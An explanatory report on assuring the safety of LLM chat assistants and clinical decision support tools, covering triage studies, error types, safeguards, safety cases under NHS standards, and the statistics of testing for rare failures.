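# Safety and assurance of AI in chat assistants and decision support tools

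## What these systems do and how they can cause harm

A chat assistant is software that answers people in open-ended conversation. Well-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that learn from text and respond to text with text. A decision support tool gives information or a recommendation to a person making a decision, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a loan officer reviewing an application. Many newer decision support tools also run on LLMs, and some look like chat assistants. Assurance means justified confidence, based on stated evidence, that either kind of system is safe enough for a stated use.

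Most of these harms are undramatic. For example, someone stays at home with a condition that needs hospital treatment, a bank turns down a borrower because software misread a payslip, or a customer books a flight relying on a refund rule that the airline never had. Safety engineers work back from such harms to hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to harm, such as a missed emergency. They then look for safeguards, which are measures around the model that prevent, catch or limit harmful outputs. A list of hazards is also the starting point for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

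### Three settings

General chat assistants reach the most people, and the best figures on risky use concern health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of the health users call the information unhelpful, but this measures satisfaction, not accuracy, and a patient who is falsely reassured may find the information helpful at first.

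OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. Five weeks earlier, the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at 230 million, and OpenAI did not explain the increase in the July announcement. Surveys of chatbot use probably miss some exposure to AI health information, because many search engines now show an AI summary above the results whether or not users want one. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 68% of the US public had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year.

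Clinical decision support is the second setting. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports from the same survey that 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to summarise patients' charts and only 17% to assist with diagnosis. Summaries also affect safety, since a chart summary that leaves out an allergy can do as much damage as a wrong diagnosis.

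Business tools are more varied. A lender's tool may pull income figures out of bank statements and suggest a credit limit, a recruiter's may rank applicants, and an insurer's may flag claims for a closer look. Customer-service assistants answer questions about orders and refunds, and some can issue refunds themselves. When software rejects an application that no person reviews, it is making the decision rather than supporting it. Business tools can also harm people other than their users. Someone who types symptoms into ChatGPT bears the consequences of a bad answer, but when a recruiter reads a bad answer about a job applicant, the consequences fall on the applicant, who may not know about the tool.

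### One request, step by step

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI had launched in January 2026, on 60 vignettes, or short written descriptions of cases. Three physicians had decided beforehand how urgent each case was. One vignette described a 36-year-old with asthma who was wheezing and had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, which the physicians marked as an emergency.

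A chat assistant's advice depends on what the user writes. A real patient would write something vaguer than a vignette, and might add that the family thinks it is nothing. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, adding remarks from relatives or friends who played the symptoms down raised the share of responses with altered advice from 8 in 240 to 32 in 240. The effect was fairly mild, because 30 of those 32 responses stayed within what the physicians had called acceptable.

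The product then adds instructions about the model's role or the length or format of its answer. Even instructions that seem routine can change the advice. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on an asthma emergency they had written, keeping its content fixed and varying the format of the reply. When the models had to choose one of four letters, GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in prose, all three were right in all 25 runs. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In a second study, on the vignettes of Ramaswamy and colleagues, prose answers scored slightly worse than the original format, so prose is not always safer. It is hard to predict how a given instruction will affect a given model.

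Many products also retrieve documents, such as guidelines or the user's own records, and have the model base its answer on them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents can be wrong or out of date. OpenAI warns users who connect their medical records that a medication may remain on the list after they stop taking it. If our patient stopped using a daily preventer inhaler but the record still lists it, the model may overestimate how well the asthma is controlled.

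When the message included test results, ChatGPT Health described the slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" and then explained why the case was probably not an emergency. It recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 runs with test results, compared with 15 of 16 runs with symptoms alone.

Filters may catch a bad output or add something to it, though a filter for asthma is unlikely to exist. The filter that failed in this study was a banner with a link to a crisis line, tested with the case of a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 runs when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the same message also included normal blood results, which did not change the danger to the patient.

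A person then has to act on the advice. Gallup found that 14% of recent users of AI health information had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of it, which Gallup projects to about 14 million US adults. Some of those visits were presumably unnecessary. A person can also get the right advice and ignore it. The supplier usually cannot see the outcome, which is what matters to the patient. If the asthma patient ends up in intensive care, hospital staff have no particular reason to ask about a chat from the night before, and OpenAI has no hospital record to compare with its logs.

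### The kinds of error

An error of commission is recommending something harmful, such as an antibiotic for a patient who is allergic to it. An error of omission is failing to recommend something the patient needs, as when a tool explains at length why urine may contain blood but never suggests a check for cancer. Omissions are easy to overlook because every sentence in the answer may be true.

Omissions also seem to be the larger problem. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, built from 100 real requests for advice from doctors to specialists. The version with tests from May and June 2026 covers 20 LLMs and four RAG tools for clinicians. Depending on the system, the advice in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases could have caused severe harm if someone had simply followed it, and omissions made up more than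 80% of the severe errors. A reviewer who checks only whether the statements in an answer are correct will miss most of these errors.

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, as with the asthma patient, and over-triage means advising more. In a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one case was a 24-year-old with a three-day sore throat and barely any fever, who could safely have stayed at home. The tool recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 runs. Under-triage can kill, while over-triage mostly wastes time and money. But neither rate means much without the other, because a tool that sent everybody to the emergency department would have an under-triage rate of zero and be useless. In this test both rates were high at the extremes of urgency, with under-triage in 33 of 64 emergency responses and over-triage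 in 83 of 128 non-urgent ones. The 64 emergency responses all came from four vignettes about two illnesses, which is too narrow a sample to establish a general rate.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. For example, a recruiter might read only the ten applications that a tool ranks highest. CITI Program, a training provider, notes in its summary of US regulators' guidance that the tendency is a particular worry in urgent settings. Wu and colleagues point out that better tools can make it worse, because the more often a tool is right, the less reason its user has to check the next answer carefully. Researchers have tested this in experiments with doctors.

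### Why a safe model does not make a safe system

A laboratory could test the model alone, find it excellent, and still miss both the stale medication list and the missing banner, because neither was a fault in the model's reasoning about asthma or suicide. The system around a model can also make up for some of its weaknesses. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the four RAG tools for clinicians had the lowest rates of severe error.

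A system's safety also depends on the use its maker intends, but people do not keep to that use. OpenAI first offered its health features in a separate space within ChatGPT, but people with access had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in the product. Evidence about the separate space would have covered less than a third of those conversations. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT draw on connected health records in any conversation, with the user's permission, including one about where to eat. This is a sensible design, but it makes the stated use much broader.

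For a similar reason, the risk depends on who uses the system. After the ChatGPT Health result, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined triage advice from OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, and found that it erred on the side of caution. Even if the two products had made identical mistakes, the risk would have differed, because a physician who reads that a wheezing patient can wait two days is in a position to object.

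The harm from using a system also has to be compared with what the person would have done without it. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases. Every system in their main comparison did better than that, but it is a low bar for patients whose doctors were already asking a specialist for advice. For members of the public, the alternative varies a great deal. Healthcare Dive reported, from OpenAI figures published in January 2026, that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, when the alternative may be a search engine or waiting until morning. For Gallup's 14%, the alternative was a visit to a provider.

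Whether an assistant helps or harms people overall depends partly on what they would have done without it. Suppose 100 people with real emergencies ask an assistant, and they all follow its advice. It sends 90 of them to hospital, an error rate of 10%. If only 70 would have gone without it, the assistant has got 20 more people to hospital. If they would otherwise have rung a nurse who sends 97, seven fewer people are treated.

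### How they differ from older software

Hospitals and banks have used rule-based decision support for decades. A classic drug-interaction checker looks up two drug codes in a table and shows a warning if the table lists an interaction. The table may contain mistakes, but a tester can check it row by row, and the checker will give the same result for the same two drugs until someone changes the table.

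A system that accepts free text has no fixed list of possible inputs. Users can describe a tight chest in endless ways, some of them ambiguous. *Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review from the time of GPT-4, lists wrong guesses about what the user meant among the weaknesses of LLMs. Newer models still have this problem. Wu and colleagues had physicians change details of their cases in ways that should not have affected the right recommendation, and every model performed worse.

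The same input can also produce different outputs. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three assistants twice, five days apart, in July 2026. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. An average score does not show this variation, which matters because a patient gets only one answer.

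The drug checker's table specifies its right answers, but no one has a complete specification for a question like "should I go to hospital?" The nearest thing is the judgement of doctors, who disagree. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review 15 especially contentious answers, the physician's own view of the proper urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. Those cases were picked for being difficult, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones, but it does mean that some "errors" in a test are disagreements about medicine.

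Finally, the supplier can change the system while people are using it. Xiao and colleagues could see only the model name, not the exact version, hidden instructions or safety settings. Any of these might have changed between the two rounds, so updates rather than chance may explain some of the inconsistency they measured. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had improved ChatGPT's recognition of when a user may need urgent care. ChatGPT Health had done badly at this in results published that February, so those results describe a product that has since changed. Drift is the general term for changes over time in inputs, users or the model that alter how well a system performs.

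### Who is responsible for what

Four parties can be involved, and the work is easiest to divide by what each controls. The model developer trains the model, and only the developer can say what went into it and when it changes. The product maker writes the instructions, chooses the documents, builds the filters and states what the product is for, so it should provide the evidence that the product is safe for that use. The deploying organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, decides which staff use the tool and on whom. It should check the tool on its own cases, monitor its performance and be ready to switch it off. The professional user makes the decision about the individual patient or applicant.

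In practice, one company can hold several of these roles. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is the developer, product maker and deployer, and there is no professional user. OpenAI encourages people to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider, but this advice offers little protection to someone who turned to a chatbot because no provider was available.

When a professional is involved, much of the responsibility tends to shift to them. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models cannot reliably signal when they are unsure. In the AMA's survey, physicians ranked clear rules on liability highest among the regulatory steps that would build their trust in AI tools.

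US law already gives some weight to the presence of a professional. A 2016 act excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's current guidance on which software is excluded is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to CITI Program's summary, software that makes recommendations to patients still counts as a device, and a tool for clinicians is more likely to count as one the less they can see of how it reached its answer. That seems the right test of responsibility too, because a doctor can fairly be held responsible for advice that she had the time and information to check.

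## Safety cases: from a list of hazards to an argument

A list of hazards shows what could go wrong with a system. From the list alone, a hospital cannot tell whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or why the supplier thinks it is. A safety case should answer both questions and lay out the reasoning and evidence so that other people can look for flaws.

Safety cases are much older than LLMs. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that British nuclear operators adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters in the late 1980s. Regulators had decided to set goals and let operators show how they met them, because detailed rules lag behind a technology that changes quickly. That is also a good reason to use safety cases for AI. The drawback is that a company seeking approval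 writes the argument for its own product.

### One hazard from start to finish

Suppose a health service wants to put a symptom-advice assistant on its website. A user describes their symptoms, an LLM asks a few questions, and the assistant recommends an ambulance, an appointment or care at home. The assistant and its test results are invented for this example.

The team first defines who will use the assistant and for what, such as adults in England who write in English about new symptoms. Parents will ask about their children anyway, so the team also has to decide what the assistant does then. Habli and colleagues propose a template with separate claims for safety inside and outside the defined conditions.

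The next step is to identify the hazards. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of York, does this with a method called SHARD. The analyst takes each piece of information that passes through the system and considers five ways it could go wrong: it never arrives, arrives when it isn't needed, arrives too early, arrives too late, or has the wrong content. In our assistant, the advice to call an ambulance might never appear, or might appear only after twelve questions, when the user has given up. Both lead to the hazard "emergency not escalated".

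The team then traces the causes. Safety engineers distinguish a fault (a defect in the system) from the failure it produces, the hazard that follows and the harm that results. For the asthma patient in the previous section, the fault could be an outdated medication list and the failure an answer that treats the asthma as well controlled. The hazard is then that an emergency is not escalated, and the harm could be a death at home. Writing out this sequence helps because a safeguard can interrupt it at any step.

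The team then rates the hazard. On the scale that NHS teams use, they score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A missed emergency can kill, so its severity is 5. If the team considers it unlikely and gives it a likelihood of 2, the hazard scores 10. The likelihood score is usually less reliable, because nobody has a failure rate for a product that has not launched. It also depends on whether the team counts failures per conversation or per year. A rate of one missed emergency per 100,000 conversations is an expected 100 a year for a service with 10 million conversations a year.

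A safety requirement turns the hazard into something a tester can check. Aftab derives requirements in layers, for the whole system, the model and its data, and links them back to hazards. Our system requirement might be that when a user describes a condition on an agreed list of emergencies, the next reply opens with an instruction to call an ambulance. The model requirement might be to recognise at least 98% of the emergencies in a test set. The data requirement might be that the test set includes messages in patients' own words. The team also needs a limit on over-triage.

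The model will still miss some emergencies, so the team adds safeguards. These might include a fixed rule that shows the emergency number whenever someone reports chest pain with breathlessness, and a button that connects the user to a nurse. The team then collects evidence on each part and writes the argument.

### The argument as a diagram

Early safety cases ran to unmanageable volumes of text. Engineers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to show the same reasoning as a diagram. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how the author breaks a goal into smaller ones, and at the bottom of each branch sits a "solution", which is GSN's word for an item of evidence. The author can attach context, which fixes the conditions under which a goal should hold, and assumptions. A hollow diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. In words, part of the diagram for our assistant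 might read:

- Goal 1: The assistant is acceptably safe for advising adults in England on new symptoms.
  - Context: the product description, the exact model version and the list of hazards.
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard in turn.
- Goal 2 (supports Goal 1): The risk from "emergency not escalated" is acceptably low.
  - Assumption: most people who read "call an ambulance now" will do so.
  - Strategy: argue over each way in which the hazard can arise.
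- Goal 3 (supports Goal 2): The model recognises emergencies in what users write.
  - Evidence: it recognised 490 of 500 test emergencies.
- Goal 4 (supports Goal 2): The chest-pain rule works whatever the model replies.
  - Evidence: results for every combination of answers that the rule accepts.
- Goal 5 (supports Goal 2): The assistant stays safe when the supplier updates the model.
  - No evidence yet (hollow diamond).

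The diagram makes the doubts easier to find. The model met its 98% requirement on average, but it has a serious fault if nine of the ten misses were heart attacks in women. The assumption under Goal 2 is about human behaviour, so no test of the model can support it. Goal 5 is empty, so the case covers only the version the team tested.

Aftab also attaches confidence arguments to particular points in the diagram. These give reasons to trust the evidence. For Goal 3, Aftab would explain who chose the 500 emergencies and why they resemble the ones real users will have.

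### The AI Clinician

In 2022 a group from London and York applied several of these steps to a real decision support tool, the AI Clinician, and then changed its model because of what they found. The tool is a research system, not an LLM, and is designed for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from the records of 17,083 patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. For every four-hour block, it sorts the patient into one of 750 states and suggests a dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

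The model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software looks for the actions that earn the most reward. Its reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous choices, each involving too much or too little of the two drugs. They then counted how often doctors had made these choices.

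| Hazardous choice | Decision points with a patient at risk | Doctors made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure: no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid already: maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

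The original AI Clinician made fewer of these choices than the doctors did on three of the four hazards. The difference on the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant. The group retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, which they set by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices, the original model made 20,079, and the retrained model made 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

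This is a modest improvement, and the group measured it on the training data. It is also unclear how many of the avoided choices would have harmed patients. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases, which suggests that the definition of "unsafe" includes some reasonable decisions. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of these patients were probably dying and that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. They did not examine what happened to patients after "safe" and "unsafe" choices.

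They did estimate the loss in performance from making the model safer. The estimated value of its decisions fell from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the doctors' decisions scored about 0. Some fall was inevitable because the new scoring deducts points for hazardous choices. Both numbers come from old records of other people's decisions, and neither means that patients would do better on the tool's advice.

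Habli and colleagues describe a second sepsis model with a more alarming fault. In 35% of cases, it recommended sudden large changes in vasopressor dose, which can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. Doctors had made such changes in only 3% of cases. The developers added a penalty for large changes and gave the model information about relative changes in dose, which reduced the rate to 8%, still more than twice the doctors' rate. They might never have measured these changes if they had not first identified the hazard.

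### A telephone assistant in NHS hospitals

Aftab's thesis applies the method to conversational software. It begins with a taxonomy that sorts failures by whether they involve the software, the hardware, the user or the surroundings. It then divides software failures by the stage where they occur: recognising speech, understanding it, deciding what to do or replying.

To see such failures happen, Aftab built a small symptom checker with only 15 to 20 training examples for each thing a user might mean. In one test, the menu offered abdominal pain as option 1. The user typed "1", and the program asked about flashing lights in front of the eyes. In another, the user mentioned "some eye discomfort". The program again asked about flashing lights and recorded the answer, "no", but never asked about the discomfort. These tests show how a small misunderstanding can turn into false reassurance, though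 the prototype was too crude to indicate how often good products fail.

The main case study is a system that NHS hospitals use, which Aftab calls Hinata to protect its identity. Hinata telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about five symptoms and decides whether they need to come back. It classifies answers with a small trained model and is not built on an LLM. Its developers and clinical staff rated the hazard of failing to refer a patient who needs it at 4 for severity, because the patient could lose sight, and 2 for likelihood. The product, 8, is "undesirable" on the NHS scale. Referring too many patients scored 2 × 2 = 4, which is acceptable.

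Aftab derived the layers of requirements from these hazards. Hinata has to confirm what patients say, fall back on a safer action when its confidence is low, and show a human supervisor both the transcript and its own interpretation. The model has to recognise at least 90% of mentions of critical symptoms, and its training data must include at least 20 different phrasings for each symptom. The GSN diagram links each hazard to test results through these requirements.

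A 90% requirement lets the model miss one critical mention in ten, so the argument depends heavily on the later safeguards. The group chose a likelihood score of 2 because it believed the safeguards worked, so the safety case has to show that they do. A more cautious team would rate the hazard twice, first without the safeguards and then with them.

### Safeguards and how to check them

Hinata relies on confirmation questions, a confidence threshold and human review. An LLM assistant can use these safeguards and several others. Each needs its own test, because a good result for the whole product does not show which of them work.

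To test retrieval, testers write questions for which they know the right passage and count how often the system finds it. They check separately whether the answer agrees with the passage, since a model can find the correct guideline and misstate it. Testers can also delete the passage to see whether the assistant reports that it has no source. The RAG tools that Wu and colleagues tested had good results, but retrieval may not be the reason, because those products may differ from the others in more than retrieval.

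An output filter examines a draft reply and blocks or changes it. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 replies, it will stop 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Staff who check the stopped replies will soon expect them to be harmless. Testers should therefore measure false alarms as well as misses. They should also vary details that ought not to matter, because ChatGPT Health's crisis banner would have passed a test that left out the blood results.

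Fixed rules are the easiest safeguard to verify. Testers can check every combination of answers to a few yes-or-no questions about chest pain and breathing, though not every way of typing those answers. It helps to avoid using the model to interpret typed answers where possible, because a plain rule would have matched "1" to the first item on Aftab's menu every time. A rule could also have blocked all of the AI Clinician's remaining hazardous choices, since the records contain the blood pressures and doses. But it would have blocked the justified ones too, so a warning to the doctor might be better.

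Abstention means that the system declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. This only works if confidence drops when the system is wrong, so testers count how many wrong answers had confidence above the threshold. They also include questions from outside the system's subject, because classifiers can be confident about input unlike anything in their training data. Aftab built a classifier that makes each prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off, and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. LLMs estimate their own certainty less reliably, though researchers have tried a confidence threshold in telemedicine. A higher threshold sends more users to staff, who need enough time to help them.

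Testers check how well a second model reviews drafts by planting known errors, including omissions, in good ones. They count how many of these errors the reviewer finds and how often it spoils a correct answer. Wu and colleagues found that combining different models produced less harmful advice than using one alone, which makes sense if different models miss different things.

Handover to a person is often the last safeguard, and a test has to cover the whole handover. The assistant may offer a nurse at the right moment, but the user could wait an hour at three in the morning, or have to explain everything again. The nurse may also miss the assistant's mistake because of automation bias.

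### When two 90% safeguards make 99%

Suppose the model in our symptom assistant misses 1,000 emergencies, and two safeguards each catch 90% of such misses. The first catches 900 and lets 100 through. If the second does as well on those 100 as it does in general, it catches 90 of them. Together the safeguards then catch 99% of the missed emergencies and let 10 through.

The calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a miss by the first makes a miss by the second no more likely. This is often false, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people described their emergency plainly and 200 described it vaguely. Each safeguard catches all of the plain cases and half of the vague ones, which is still 900 out of 1,000. The first safeguard misses 100 vague cases, and the second catches only half of those. The pair therefore misses 50 people instead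 of ten, and catches 95%. In the worst case, both safeguards miss the same 100 people, so the second adds nothing.

If each of two safeguards misses a share *m* of cases and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). With *m* at 10%, both miss 1% of cases when *r* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. Testers cannot estimate *r* by testing each safeguard separately. They have to run both on the same cases and count how often both miss.

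Aftab reports that Hinata's developers and clinical staff considered missed referrals unlikely because the system has "multiple, independent safety barriers". The system's design gives some reason to doubt this. Reviewers check calls when the software is uncertain, plus a routine sample, so they may never see a mistake the software made with high confidence. They compare the software's interpretation with the transcript, so an error in speech recognition can mislead both the model and the reviewer unless someone plays the recording. Reading the answers back to the patient is probably the most independent safeguard, because patients know what they meant, but their "yes" or "no" goes through the same speech recognition.

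### Where a general-purpose model fits

Hinata asks about five symptoms, but an LLM can discuss almost anything, and its developer trains it without knowing every product that will use it. Habli and colleagues respond with a template of four linked arguments, which they call BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded). The first is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. It rests on a second argument about the whole system and its hazards, like the one for our symptom assistant. The second rests on a third argument about a model built for a specific purpose, a fourth about a general-purpose model, or both.

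The safety argument for a general-purpose model is that its capabilities will not lead to unacceptable outcomes, either because the model cannot cause them or because controls prevent them. Much of the work on such arguments is about catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. A health service that builds on an LLM may need that evidence from the developer, but it cannot rely on it alone, because a model that reliably refuses to help with weapons may still fail to recognise meningitis.

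The ethical layer of the BIG template requires a claim that benefits and risks fall fairly across the people affected, which a hazard score leaves out. Our assistant could reduce the total number of missed emergencies while missing more of them among people who write poor English, and an average risk figure would hide this. BIG is still a template, however, and Habli and colleagues illustrate its parts with separate examples, including a robot that helps people dress and a satellite that detects wildfires. They say that the field urgently needs case studies of real AI systems.

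### What the NHS standards demand

Two NHS standards already require safety cases for health software in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software, such as hospitals and general practices. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), manufacturers must manage clinical risk in proportion to its size, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. This documentation includes a hazard log, which records each hazard and its controls, and a clinical safety case report.

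The deploying organisation has to assess and manage the risks in its own setting. The manufacturer of our symptom assistant could show that the software offers urgent users a nurse, but only the health service can show that a nurse will be available. This arrangement would not cover a chatbot that people choose for themselves at home, because no NHS organisation has adopted it.

The legal force of the standards is not entirely clear. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, guidance last reviewed in January 2023, describes compliance as legally required. The 2026 review describes a weaker duty, under which health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. Newer laws make it possible to require compliance, including from IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

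The current versions of the standards date from 2018, well before hospitals had LLMs to assess. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified gaps, including the governance of AI. They also thought compliance checks were too weak, so updating the text for AI would solve only part of the problem. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a public consultation on improving the standards.

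Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes keeping the existing documents and adding explanations of the model's behaviour at five points, from the first list of hazards to monitoring after release. For instance, a hazard log could record which patient details most influence a sepsis warning, and staff could later check whether those influences had changed. This would add little bureaucracy, but Gigiu illustrates it only with a simulated system. It also suits a model that weighs a fixed set of measurements better than it suits an LLM, whose explanation can sound convincing when the advice is wrong, as ChatGPT Health's did for the asthma patient.

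Aftab suggests extending hazard analysis for LLMs in a different way, by applying it to the information that passes between the model, its instructions and the documents it retrieves. This would be more likely to catch the outdated medication list.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The usual example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and had treated the task as paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that the method can become bureaucratic in this way.

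Defenders of the method reply that authors should search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is accurate. Our assistant recognised 490 of 500 test emergencies, but doctors may have written those cases in tidier language than patients use, or the model may have seen similar cases in training. The team either answers each defeater with new evidence or records it in the safety case as an open doubt. An independent reviewer with nothing to gain from the launch is more likely to find inconvenient defeaters.

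In Hinata's safety case, one requirement is that the model must detect irrelevant or unfamiliar remarks with at least 90% accuracy, but the matching goal in the diagram is that it identifies them "with at least 90 percent confidence". Confidence is the model's own estimate, and a model can be confidently wrong, as an earlier chapter of the same thesis discusses. This may only be loose wording, but a reviewer should ask whether the test measured accuracy or confidence.

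There is little evidence that safety cases prevent harm, with or without these precautions. Habli and colleagues concede that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work. Aftab interviewed one technical and two clinical staff about Hinata's safety case, and all three found it useful. The technical interviewee said that it forced people to think in a structured way, while the medical director valued it as "a governance wrapper" for reassuring the board. Three favourable opinions cannot show that patients are safer, and critics worry about precisely this use of a document to reassure a board. The two sepsis models provide better evidence, because the safety work measurably changed what the software recommended. But that change came from defining and counting hazards, which a team can do without writing a safety case.

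## How much testing a low failure rate requires

The symptom assistant in the previous section missed 10 of 500 test emergencies, so its team could estimate a failure rate. A test with no failures is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the test may have been too short.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the failures are independent. The chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

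- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, at least 95% of tests this long would have produced at least one failure, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In 2025, physicians watched 100 patients chat with AMIE, a Google research system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). With no stops in 100 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the rate of safety stops is about 3%, which would be about 30,000 a day at a million conversations a day. The real rate is probably far lower, but 100 conversations are too few to show that.

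For a target of one serious failure in 100,000 conversations, setting 3/*n* equal to 1/100,000 gives *n* = 300,000. All 300,000 conversations have to be free of serious failures and correctly graded. At a million conversations a day, a system that just meets the target would still produce ten serious failures a day, or about 3,650 a year.

If failures do turn up, the test has to be longer:

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
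|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630,000 |

A system that fails on average once in 100,000 conversations has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. A system ten times safer would still fail this test about a quarter of the time. To pass, developers therefore need a system much better than the target, or a much longer test.

Grading also takes a lot of time. If a doctor needs five minutes per conversation, 300,000 conversations take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs.

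### When the grader makes mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. If the true failure rate is *θ*, the grader will on average report:

measured rate = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

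*θ* = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to LLM judges. They estimate the judge's error rates from a smaller set of answers that people have also graded, and widen the confidence interval to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, this judge will mark 13% as wrong, and the formula corrects this to 5%.

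The correction works much less well for rare failures. Suppose 300,000 conversations contain 30 serious failures, a rate of 0.01%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The judge flags 27 of the failures and about 3,000 harmless conversations, so most of its flags are false alarms, as with the output filter in the previous section. The measured rate is 1.01%, about 100 times the true rate.

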